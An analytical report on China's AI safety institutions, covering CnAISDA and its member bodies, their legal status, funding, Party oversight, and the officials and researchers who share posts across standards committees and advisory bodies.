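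CnAISDA returned to Shanghai for WAIC 2026, where on 18 July it organised a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, with sessions on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. This was a respectable turnout for a body meant to connect China with foreign institutes, though it is unclear from the report whether any foreign safety institute sent staff.

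The talks were more technical than the launch. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He grouped the risks under misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also argued that shared standards and reproducible evaluations would build trust and that isolation could not. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model" for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should play, which the association had not fully settled for itself.

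According to the workshop report, CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. These aims go beyond representing China in dialogue. But the work presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, and the report mentions no test, paper or standard that the association produced itself.

### The evidence on its official status

Statements about CnAISDA's place in the Chinese state rest on different kinds of evidence, and the most specific one has the thinnest support.

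| Source and date | What it reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina, 6 February 2025 | No clear indication that the association is a formal government office | Public documents: its website, the Paris event listings and Chinese social media |
| Fu, February 2025 | Established "with government support" and equivalent to other countries' institutes | Her own public statement, with no supporting document |
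| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | Credible claims of government support, but an unclear relationship; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is a possible sponsor | Dozens of interviews, plus Chinese media and Party documents |
| Concordia AI, on a July 2025 speech | An official from an NDRC centre says several institutions set it up "with the support of the government" | A public speech |
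| Sheehan, 2026 | Not formally part of the government, but "under the NDRC" | What unnamed people told him and others |

The entries in the table are consistent with each other, because a government can support a body without making it a government office. Fu did not specify whether "support" meant money, a minister's approval or only permission to go to Paris and use China's name. She had once been a senior official, but by 2025 she was speaking as a Tsinghua figure with an interest in the association's success. Foreign institutes would be more likely to deal with the association if they believed it had official backing.

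The evidence of government support for the association became much stronger in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, endorsed it at the WAIC plenary. Concordia AI had noted in the spring that no government representative had endorsed the association in public, and Huo was the first to do so. His remarks show that the government backed the founding, but they do not establish that the NDRC supervises the association, and he credited the institutions with founding it.

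The evidence that the NDRC supervises CnAISDA is only hearsay. In the main text of his guide to China's AI bureaucracy, Sheehan lists the association as one of two organisations under the commission, alongside the National Data Administration, a government body created in 2023. He says in a footnote that the association is not formally part of the government and that people "told" him where it sits. Singer and colleagues had raised the NDRC as a possibility a year earlier. Sheehan commented on a draft of their paper and cites it, so the two accounts may draw on some of the same conversations.

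The claim is nonetheless believable. The NDRC's coordinating role would make it a natural home for the association, and it was an NDRC official who confirmed the government's backing. The commission is also involved in AI diplomacy. On 17 July 2026, the day before the association's workshop, it released a plan for international AI cooperation that includes work on safety governance, according to LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). This evidence makes the commission a likely patron, but it would also fit an arrangement in which the NDRC helped launch the association and then left it largely alone.

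An outsider cannot tell from the word "under" how much control the NDRC has over CnAISDA. If the NDRC approves the association's statements and chooses who speaks for it, a foreign institute that talks to CnAISDA is in effect talking to the government. If the NDRC only sponsored the association's creation, the institute may be talking to something closer to a group of well-connected professors.

The association's 2026 activities show no later change in its status. I-AIIG's report on the July workshop lists the same eight members and describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network started jointly by universities, research institutions and think tanks. It says the association represents China but names no supervising ministry. It also leaves out the phrase about government support that I-AIIG used in February 2025, though someone may simply have rewritten a standard paragraph.

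China can make official backing explicit. Two days before the workshop, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a separate intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues report that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, signed for China. CnAISDA has no comparable public document. It also has no visible staff or budget of its own, so it depends on its eight members for nearly everything it does. Any government control over its work would mostly have to go through those members.

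## Legal form, funding and Party oversight of the research institutions

The government's control over each of CnAISDA's eight members depends on the member's legal form, its funding and who appoints its head. Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from foreign researchers and the institutions' own publicity, which seldom cite charters or budgets. The institutions' legal categories help show which officials have which powers over them.

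### Public, private and "new-type" institutions

Chinese law classifies non-profit bodies partly by whose assets founded them. National registration rules from 1998 define a public institution (*shiye danwei*) as a body that a state organ, or another organisation using state assets, sets up to provide a public service such as education, science or health. A public institution must get official approval and then register with the office that controls state staffing, so its sponsor usually has a say over its purpose, posts and budget. State universities and ministry research institutes typically take this form.

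A private non-enterprise unit is a non-profit body that companies, public institutions, social organisations or individuals set up with non-state assets. Despite the name, its founder can be a state university. Under separate rules from 1998, the civil affairs department registers the body and can cancel its registration. A "professional supervisory unit", normally a government agency in the same field, must approve its creation and takes part in its annual inspection. Reforms since 2013 have let some science groups register without a supervisor, but an organisation that officials distrust can still find it hard to register.

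Beijing and Shanghai also use the label "new-type research and development institution", which is a policy category, not a legal form. The science ministry's 2019 guidelines describe these institutions as independent legal entities with varied investors, modern management and flexible hiring. They may register as public institutions, private non-enterprise units or companies, so the label alone does not indicate who owns a laboratory.

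The label itself brings some supervision. STCSM, Shanghai's science and technology commission, has registered 36 of these institutions and issued rules for registering them and reviewing their performance. In another report, STCSM describes long-term funding for those that take on strategic tasks. Such funding should let a laboratory take more risks, but the city presumably decides which tasks are strategic, and it also reviews the results.

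Under the Communist Party's constitution, any research institute, company or social organisation with at least three full Party members should have a Party organisation. In some public institutions, the director works under the leadership of the Party committee, which discusses and decides major questions. In institutions where the director has sole charge, and in social organisations, the Party body has a weaker formal role, mainly promoting Party policy and managing members. One can therefore tell little from the presence of a Party committee in a laboratory without knowing which arrangement applies.

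### The ministry's research units

CAICT and CCID are the simplest cases, because both sit under MIIT. This is consistent with their being public institutions, and the ministry presumably chooses their heads. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest's October 2024 review, says that CAICT's experts often publish articles setting out the ministry's perspective and contribute to policy and legislation. A CAICT paper on AI risk is therefore some evidence of what the ministry thinks, or at least of what it is willing to see published, but poor evidence of what CAICT's researchers would say if the ministry disagreed.

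CAICT also carries out projects for the government. In July 2024, a vice minister from MIIT attended the Beijing launch of a centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that CAICT would do the centre's work. CAICT seems very unlikely to turn down such a job, though an independent institute could.

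CAICT's name often appears alongside those of two related bodies. It leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies and universities, and it houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for evaluating AI. Key laboratories do research under the direction of ministries, and a successful MIIT laboratory can get priority when it applies for the higher rank of State Key Laboratory. An expert told Elmgren and Guest that the evaluation laboratory does technical work under CAICT's management, and they found its website on a subdomain of the alliance's. A document that carries all three names is therefore closer to the work of one institution than of three independent ones.

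According to Singer and colleagues, CCID's work for the military industry includes testing, as well as developing what CCID calls military-civilian innovation products. Since CCID also serves industry bodies, it probably earns money from clients, and CAICT may too. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies submit models to CAICT partly because a good score helps sell the product, but it is unclear whether they pay for the test.

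Income from clients could reduce the ministry's control over a unit's budget, but not its power to reorganise the unit. It would also give the unit a reason to keep its clients happy, and a safety evaluator's clients are the companies whose models it tests.

### The Academy and the universities

The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public institution directly under the State Council. Unlike CAICT, it is not part of a ministry that both regulates AI companies and promotes their growth, so it does not have that conflict of interest, but it still has a state parent. It also works with the city of Beijing and leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, which it founded with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. "Superalignment" here means keeping AI systems that surpass human abilities safe and under control.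 According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the laboratory has more than 50 researchers, in fields from brain science to ethics.

Tsinghua and Peking universities are state universities, so Article 39 of China's Higher Education Law places each president under the leadership of the university's Party committee. The committee leads ideological and political work, decides what departments and institutes the university has and who heads them, and decides major questions of reform and development. The president runs teaching, research and administration, and the law requires the committee to support the president in doing so independently.

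A Tsinghua body such as I-AIIG, founded in 2020, probably has no legal existence apart from the university, so the university's Party committee can decide whether the institute continues and who leads it. Article 39 does not require the committee to read research papers before they are published. A professor may not need anyone's permission under this law to publish an awkward finding, but the committee could object, and it controls the professor's institute.

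Singer and colleagues observe that university presidents are generally Party officials and conclude that research directions stay in line with national objectives. Their conclusion concerns the choice of topics and does not show how often a committee interferes with a particular result.

According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and they bring technical knowledge and foreign contacts that officials lack. An adviser who only repeats the official view is of little use to officials, so senior professors may have more room to speak than their legal position suggests. This freedom would depend on who they are and whether they speak in private, and a junior researcher with the same findings could not count on it.

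### State-backed laboratories

The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI, according to Elmgren and Guest. BAAI dates from 2018 and seems to have been part of the "Zhiyuan Plan", which the city and the ministry announced around the same time. The plan called for a high-level joint laboratory to address basic ethical questions and promote "indigenous innovation". BAAI's founders therefore wanted it to help China compete in AI as well as to think about the technology's consequences.

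BAAI's legal form is less certain. Baseten's *BAAI* describes it as a "private non-profit organization", but this is a catalogue page from a company that hosts AI models, which is weak evidence on a point of Chinese law. The description need not conflict with state funding, because a private non-enterprise unit is defined by its founding assets and can keep that status if it later receives government grants. If BAAI has this form, the city and the ministry fund a laboratory that neither formally owns. Their influence would come from the grants and from whichever agency supervises its registration, and BAAI could in principle find other funding.

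It is also unclear who chooses BAAI's leaders. The October 2024 review names Zhang Hongjiang as chairman and Huang Tiejun as dean, while a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest calls Huang the chairman. The review may have used an out-of-date title, or one of the texts may be wrong. A published appointment notice would settle who held the post and probably show which authority made the appointment.

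The Shanghai AI Lab began as part of the city's effort to attract AI companies. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that the acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it in July 2020 at the close of the World AI Conference. At the same ceremony, investors and companies signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, including industrial projects from Baidu and Huawei. According to its website, the lab aims to support China's AI industry and produce original AI theories and technologies. Elmgren and Guest note that safety is not its stated focus, although it has done a good deal of safety research.

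The Shanghai government funds the laboratory. Some unofficial sources also describe it as a national laboratory, an elite status that would probably bring central government funding, but Elmgren and Guest do not confirm this. They also found that one evaluation guide lists the laboratory as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. Its registered name may therefore differ from the one on its research papers, so anyone looking for its charter or accounts would have to search under both.

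The laboratory's directors have come from industry. Tang Xiao'ou, who led it until his death in late 2023, founded SenseTime, a computer vision company that the US government has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhou Bowen, a former longtime IBM researcher, had succeeded Tang by mid-2024. Elmgren and Guest found some overlap between the staff of the laboratory and SenseTime but did not measure it. A director with a career outside the bureaucracy may depend less on official favour. But Tang led a state-funded laboratory after founding a company whose products a safety evaluator might have to test.

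On 8 July 2024, several Shanghai city bureaus also created a safety body from existing institutions. The Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory is a partnership between the Shanghai AI Lab's governance research centre and a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. At the end of the year, *AI Safety in China* said it had seen no news of any activity by the laboratory. Such a partnership is easy to announce and then let lapse, since it may have no staff or budget to cut.

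Less is known about the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose registered legal form and funding sources are unclear. STCSM lists it among the city's new-type institutions and highlights its work with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto on privacy-preserving computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and medical technology. The commission also praises the institute for driver-assistance technology that is now widely used. It presents all of this work as support for industry. If the city judges Qi Zhi mainly by such results, a paper on the dangers of advanced AI would earn the institute little credit but would not necessarily harm it.

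### Who supervises Beijing-AISI

Accounts of Beijing-AISI differ on when it began and which body it belongs to. AI Safety in China reports that several bureaus of the Beijing government established the institute on 3 September 2024, and DigiChina also dates the launch to September. Elmgren and Guest wrote in November 2024 that Zeng Yi led it "as of mid-2024". They may have used the phrase loosely, or Zeng may have started work before the public launch. The September date has better support because AI Safety in China gives the exact day and says who founded the institute. The legal registration could have a different date.

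Asia Society places Beijing-AISI under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but a Beijing Normal University laboratory website describes it as a new-type research and development institution supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The website lists the Academy only as one of several partners that contribute researchers, alongside Peking University, Tsinghua, CAICT and Beijing Normal University itself.

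Zeng's several jobs probably explain the confusion. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists three of them: professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, founding dean of Beijing-AISI, and director of the Beijing Key Laboratory on safety and superalignment. The Institute of Automation does lead the Key Laboratory, so anyone who thought the laboratory and Beijing-AISI were the same organisation would put both under the Academy.

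Beijing-AISI is therefore most likely a municipal body headed by an Academy scientist. Its founding by city bureaus is consistent with supervision by a city bureau, and the case for it being an Academy body seems to rest on personal ties. Some uncertainty remains because a partner university's web page is weaker evidence than a charter, and the "new-type" label doesn't specify its registered form.

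The supervising bureau's role matters for independence because it handles industrial policy in the city, much as MIIT does for the country, and Beijing has a large AI industry to protect. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025), the city had more than 2,400 AI companies in 2024, and its core AI industries were worth nearly 350 billion yuan, half the national total. The announcement also lists four new AI research institutions among the city's achievements. A bureau with this job would have conflicting interests in handling a report that a local company's model was dangerous.

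Beijing-AISI also has commercial ties. Beijing Normal University names six companies among its strategic partners, including RealAI, an AI security start-up co-founded by a Tsinghua professor. Beijing-AISI says on its page on a model-sharing site that it plans to build "Safe AI Foundational Models" with partners, alongside systems for evaluating ethics and safety. If it goes ahead, it will have the same interest as the Shanghai AI Lab in how its own models compare with those it tests.

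### Concordia AI and the rules for non-state groups

None of the public descriptions of Concordia AI mentions a state founder. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile of Concordia's founder and chief executive, calls it a "social enterprise" with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a start-up. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces it as "an independent Beijing-based organization", but this is a podcast on which Tse and a colleague were the guests. These are friendly introductions, and none is presented as the result of an inquiry into who funds Concordia or who could close it.

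China has no national legal category of social enterprise, so the term does not show how Concordia is registered. A company registers with the market regulator and does not need a government agency to sponsor it, but it would find it hard to rely on charitable donations. A private non-enterprise unit can more easily present itself to donors as a charity, but it faces closer supervision. A group that wanted to criticise official policy would probably be safer as a company, if it could find customers.

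Stricter rules apply to foreign funding. Since January 2017, a law on overseas non-governmental organisations has required a foreign non-profit working in mainland China either to register an office with the police and find an approved Chinese body to supervise it, or to work through a Chinese partner and file each temporary activity with the police. People and organisations on the mainland may not accept funding from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. A Beijing safety group that wanted a grant from an American foundation would depend on officials letting the foundation operate. Fees from companies fall outside this law, so a non-state research group has a strong reason to sell its services.

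Concordia's sources of income are unclear. If most of its money comes from fees, it may be more independent of officials than BAAI or CAICT, but it will depend on its clients. If foundations support it, their legal position in China matters. Its Singapore office may be registered separately and keep its own accounts, which would make its funding even harder to determine from a description of the whole organisation.

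Officials can also influence Concordia through the access they give it. Tse is an expert member of the safety committee of the alliance that CAICT leads, and also advises the World AI Conference. In March 2024 Concordia and CAICT jointly invited submissions on good practice in managing frontier AI risk. Concordia could lose such opportunities without anyone breaking a rule or changing its registration, which gives it a reason to be tactful about state bodies. This matters to foreign readers because much of what they know about those bodies comes from Concordia's newsletter and reports. Readers can check the newsletter's factual items, which usually describe public documents and events, but it is harder for them to judge what Concordia chooses to leave out.

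### How the 2024 review chose its institutions

Elmgren and Guest searched in three ways for Chinese bodies that foreign safety institutes might work with. They read English-language work on AI governance in China, including publications by Concordia AI and Sheehan. They searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou for two possible translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

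To be included, a body had to perform at least one of a safety institute's three main functions and be part of the government or closely linked to it. Where the function was only a minor part of a body's work, Elmgren and Guest looked for more than one sign of it, such as several publications. They reasoned that bodies with government ties would have more influence on policy and would be more natural partners for foreign institutes, which are themselves governmental.

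The second test removed most university and company groups. Elmgren and Guest recognised that these groups are often closer to the state in China than elsewhere, so they kept only those with "unusually close connections" to policymaking. They also left out bodies that fund safety research without doing any, such as the National Natural Science Foundation. For information on the excluded groups, they recommend Concordia AI's databases of technical safety research and evaluations.

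These choices suited the review's purpose, but because it looked for institutions with government links, it can't show how common such links are among Chinese safety researchers as a whole. It would leave out a university group that studies loss of control but has no special ties to a ministry, however good the group's work. The selection did anticipate the government's own choice fairly well. The review had described most of the institutions in CnAISDA, according to an August 2025 note on its web page, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

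Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, passed both tests, but Elmgren and Guest judged it less suitable as an international partner. The Shenzhen and Guangdong provincial governments back it, and unofficial sources describe it as a national laboratory. It supplied the computing power for two of the most advanced Chinese models of 2021. Its director, Gao Wen, has written in detail about how people might lose control of AI, including in a Party newspaper, and spoke to the Politburo about AI in 2018.

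The objection to Peng Cheng Lab was its close links to the Chinese military. The lab is one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practise attacking and defending computer systems in a simulated environment, and it formally collaborates with the military's National University of Defense Technology. Elmgren and Guest acknowledge that its cyber range experience might equip it to assess AI's cybersecurity risks. But some of its work is probably for offensive operations, so a foreign institute that shared its own methods for testing hacking ability with the lab could help the Chinese military.

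That judgement is about the danger to a foreign partner and does not address whether Peng Cheng's published safety research is reliable. The lab is not part of CnAISDA, but military links alone can't explain this, because CCID is a member and works for the military industry. The review has no entry for CCID. A foreign institute that accepted Elmgren and Guest's reasons for caution about Peng Cheng would want to ask similar questions about CCID before sharing technical material with CnAISDA.

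### The institutions compared

Funding is better documented than appointments. The weaker documentation of appointments is a serious gap because the power to replace the head mattered so much at CAISI. "Unknown" in the table means the published accounts don't include that detail, though a charter or registry entry may well contain it.

| Body | Legal form | Main funder | Who appoints the head |
|---|---|---|---|
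| CAICT | Research unit under MIIT, probably a public institution | Unknown; probably MIIT, perhaps also clients | Unknown; probably MIIT |
| CCID | Research unit under MIIT, probably a public institution | Unknown; probably MIIT and clients | Unknown; probably MIIT |
| Institute of Automation | Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably a public institution | Unknown; probably the state through the Academy | Unknown |
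| Tsinghua and Peking universities | State universities under the leadership of their Party committees | The state; other shares unknown | Unknown; presidents are generally Party officials |
| BAAI | Unknown; one weak source says private non-profit | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Unknown; may have a different registered name | Shanghai city government, possibly also the central government | Unknown |
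| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | New-type institution; registered form unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Beijing-AISI | New-type institution under a Beijing city bureau; registered form unknown | Unknown; probably the city | Unknown |
| Peng Cheng Lab | Unknown; possibly a national laboratory | Shenzhen and Guangdong governments, possibly also the central government | Unknown |
| Concordia AI | "Social enterprise"; registered form unknown | Unknown | Unknown; its founder is chief executive |

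## Shared posts, committees and alliances

The people who run China's AI safety institutions usually hold other posts, including seats on committees that advise ministries or write national standards. These posts let officials hear from researchers and let researchers learn what officials want, even where a ministry has no formal power over an institute. Because of this overlap, agreement between two Chinese bodies may deserve less weight, since both positions may come from the same person.

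### Six people and their posts

Xue Lan has the closest formal ties to the central government. His official biography at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, *Lan Xue*, lists him as dean of the college, director of I-AIIG, chair of the national expert committee on AI governance and a counsellor of the State Council. The premier appoints counsellors to study policy questions and advise the government.

The biography is undated, but later pages confirm parts of it. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) described Xue as an adviser to its AI committee and dean of Schwarzman College, and in July Tsinghua I-AIIG identified him as its dean. His chairmanship of the expert committee is harder to date. Asia Society described him as the current chair in 2026, but Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that he "was" the chair, which may mean only that he held the post in 2021.

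Andrew Yao's listed posts are academic. In July 2026 he was dean of Tsinghua's school of AI and director of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. He also helps convene the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, and an undated list of its participants names him as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. He therefore seems to hold senior posts at two of CnAISDA's eight members. His standing with the leadership appears to be personal, since Xi Jinping sent him a public letter in 2024 praising his scientific work.

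Fu Ying was a career diplomat before she took charge of Tsinghua's security studies centre, which she still led when it published her Paris remarks in February 2025. Asia Society, citing I-AIIG's own pages, says she is also the institute's honorary dean. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable. She was CnAISDA's main public advocate, yet Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on its website.

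Zeng Yi has the longest list of posts. In March 2026 he chaired a Beijing meeting on frontier AI risk as dean of Beijing-AISI and co-chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee. The conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists both his Beijing-AISI post and his job directing an ethics research centre at the Institute of Automation. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, Zeng's own list of his posts, dates his role on the national expert committee to 2019, his role on the AI committee of the national science and technology ethics committee to 2020, and his role as deputy chair of a governance committee in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to 2021.

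Carnegie Council's undated profile *Yi Zeng* adds that Zeng founded an AI ethics research centre at BAAI and was a chief scientist at I-AIIG. Either role may have ended, but if he still holds both, he has ties to three CnAISDA members.

Zhou Bowen sat on the national expert committee in 2019 while working for the online retailer JD.com. In spring 2026 he directed the Shanghai AI Lab and chaired a new national working group on AI safety standards, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). SESEC, a European standards liaison office in China, attended some of the meetings, so its report is an observer's account, not an official notice of appointment.

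The state newspaper China Daily (2025) identified Wei Kai in September of that year as director of CAICT's AI research institute and a vice-chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee. By April 2026, Wei was also secretary general of MIIT's AI standards committee, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026).

### The national expert committee

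The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the national expert committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations on AI governance and look for areas of international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven members as Xue, Zeng, Zhou, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii. None of them was a ministry official, but the ministry presumably chose all seven.

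Four of the seven held posts, then or later, at institutions that founded CnAISDA. Xue was at Tsinghua, Zeng at the Institute of Automation and Huang at Peking University. Huang later led BAAI, and Zhou went to the Shanghai AI Lab. CnAISDA, which appeared in Paris in 2025, therefore brought together people who had advised the same ministry six years earlier.

The committee published its first document, eight principles for "responsible AI", in June 2019. The science minister had announced in May that the committee was drafting them, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent in written recommendations. The principles include fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, and the last one calls for continued research into the future risks of more advanced AI. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that require AI to always remain under human control.

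The principles carry no penalties, so their effect depends on whether companies and regulators choose to use them. A year after publication, Xue, the chair of the committee that wrote them, said more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles but firms needed to do more, especially on users' privacy (Yicai Global, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*).

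Scholars disagree somewhat about who leads groups like this. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rongsheng Zhu describe a "community of practice", a fairly stable set of people from government, universities and companies who learn from each other by working on the same problems. They say government actors cultivate and lead this community. Singer and colleagues emphasize policy entrepreneurs more, people who use expertise and connections to get an idea adopted as policy. They credit a small group, including Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng, with bringing foreign ideas about severe AI risk into Chinese institutions.

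The expert committee's record fits both accounts. The ministry created the committee and decided its purpose, but it needed specialists to decide what the principles should say. Qiao-Franco and Zhu's emphasis would be supported if officials had asked for the clause on human control, and the emphasis on policy entrepreneurs would be supported if Zeng or Xue had brought the idea to reluctant officials. The published text doesn't show who proposed the clause, because it carries only the committee's name.

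According to Asia Society, I-AIIG supports the work of the expert committee, so Xue's institute at Tsinghua helps staff or inform a committee that Xue chairs. The foreign ministry also relies on the institute for expertise. It therefore serves two ministries, which gives it unusual access but also means there are two sets of officials it would not want to offend.

### TC260 and its AI safety working group

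TC260 is a technical committee within China's national standards body. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was preparing over 80 more. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute.

Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that on 20 March 2026 TC260 publicly invited organisations to join Working Group 9 (WG9), a new group on AI *anquan*. TC260 formally established the group at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March. SESEC counted 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. WG9's members are therefore organisations that applied to join, rather than individuals whom a ministry picked. TC260 probably accepted the applications and made Zhou the chair, but this is unclear.

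WG9 surveys existing AI safety standards, proposes a framework for future standards and develops new ones. At its first meeting, it discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards already in development. Its second plenary, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, drew more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations, who discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

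Broad membership does not give the members control of the agenda. The CAC proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting. Some participants worried that "intelligent agent" lacked a clear definition and that binding rules might come too early. Another mandatory standard covers AI services that imitate human companions. WG9 was still working on it when the CAC issued its final regulation on these services in April 2026, so the group now has to revise its text to match. In both cases the regulator set the direction and left the technical detail to the group. Zhou's laboratory can probably influence that detail more easily than it can stop a standard the CAC wants.

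TC260 also issues guidance that is not a formal standard, such as its 2026 guidelines on AI ethics and safety. Tsinghua, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft them, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Tsinghua, which belongs to CnAISDA, thus wrote official guidance with a regulator's standards committee and companies that the guidance covers.

### The industry alliance

A group of institutions including CAICT and CESI set up the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in October 2017 under the leadership of the NDRC, the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC. Luong and Arnold explain in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021) that the government sponsor of such an alliance typically funds it and supervises its decisions. The alliance describes itself as market-driven, and most of its members are companies.

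Luong and Arnold tested that description by sorting the 567 members named on the alliance's website in March 2020. Companies made up about nine-tenths of the list, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair positions, compared with 19 percent of the next tier and 9 percent of ordinary members. Luong and Arnold infer that when the central government's priorities differ from those of ordinary members, the alliance's work probably reflects the government's more than the members'. The alliance has more than doubled in size since their count.

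The alliance also runs competitions whose winners can receive state support. iDeepWise, the medical AI winner in 2018, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. A start-up hoping for such support has a reason to stay on good terms with the organisers.

By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Organisations apply to join, but it is less clear who chooses the leaders. The chair of the alliance's new Strategic Committee, Wang Jiangping, is a former vice minister of MIIT. Wei Kai heads the General Group and presented the alliance's annual report. In 2025 the alliance published 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications. It has also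 released a second version of its system for testing AI safety and, with CAICT, voluntary safety commitments for companies.

Some of this work can end up in ministry standards. MIIT's own AI standards committee began in December 2024. Its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). Unlike WG9, this committee did not start with an open call. Under the ministry's plan, the chair, deputies and members would all join by invitation, and CAICT would host the secretariat and help pay for it.

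By April 2026 the ministry's committee had issued 23 standards, and another 261 were proposed or under study. SESEC expects the alliance to be the main link between companies and the ministry on standards. Wei holds senior posts in both the alliance, where companies develop specifications, and the committee, which turns some of them into ministry standards. This makes coordination easier, but it also means that support for a standard from CAICT, the alliance and the committee does not amount to three separate endorsements.

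### Counting shared members

The table shows how closely these bodies are connected by marking which of the six people are linked to each of six bodies. "Yes" means that a published source gives the person a named post in the body. For CnAISDA, it can also mean that descriptions of its website include the person among its experts or leaders. AI Frontiers names Zeng, Zhou and Wei among those on the site. "WIC committee" is the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders in 2022 included Alibaba, Tencent and two state-linked internet bodies.

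| Person | CnAISDA | National expert committee | WIC committee | Industry alliance | WG9 | Beijing-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fu Ying | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Zhou Bowen | Yes | Yes (2019) | – | – | Yes | – |
| Wei Kai | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

To find how many people two bodies share, count the rows with "yes" in both columns. CnAISDA and the national expert committee, for example, share Xue, Zeng and Zhou, so their count is three. The same step for every pair gives these results:

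| | National expert committee | WIC committee | Industry alliance | WG9 | Beijing-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| National expert committee | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WIC committee | | | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Industry alliance | | | | 0 | 1 |
| WG9 | | | | | 0 |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs of bodies share at least one person. Beijing-AISI shares Zeng with CnAISDA, although it is not among the eight members that DigiChina found on CnAISDA's website. All of Beijing-AISI's links in the table depend on Zeng, and without him the number of connected pairs would fall from twelve to seven.

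Although Beijing-AISI was left out of CnAISDA, other evidence suggests that its connection to CnAISDA goes beyond one person. Beijing-AISI helps organise the World Internet Conference's safety programme, which has CAICT as a member and has invited experts from the Shanghai AI Lab and Peking University. All three institutions belong to CnAISDA. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the programme, also lists Zeng and four other contributors in a single group under Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the Beijing Key Laboratory.

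### What the count misses

The selection of people inflates the result, because these six are prominent partly for holding many posts. A random sample of researchers at the same institutions would almost certainly overlap less. The count also depends on old information. If Zhou has left the national expert committee since 2019, the committee's count with CnAISDA falls to two and its link to WG9 disappears.

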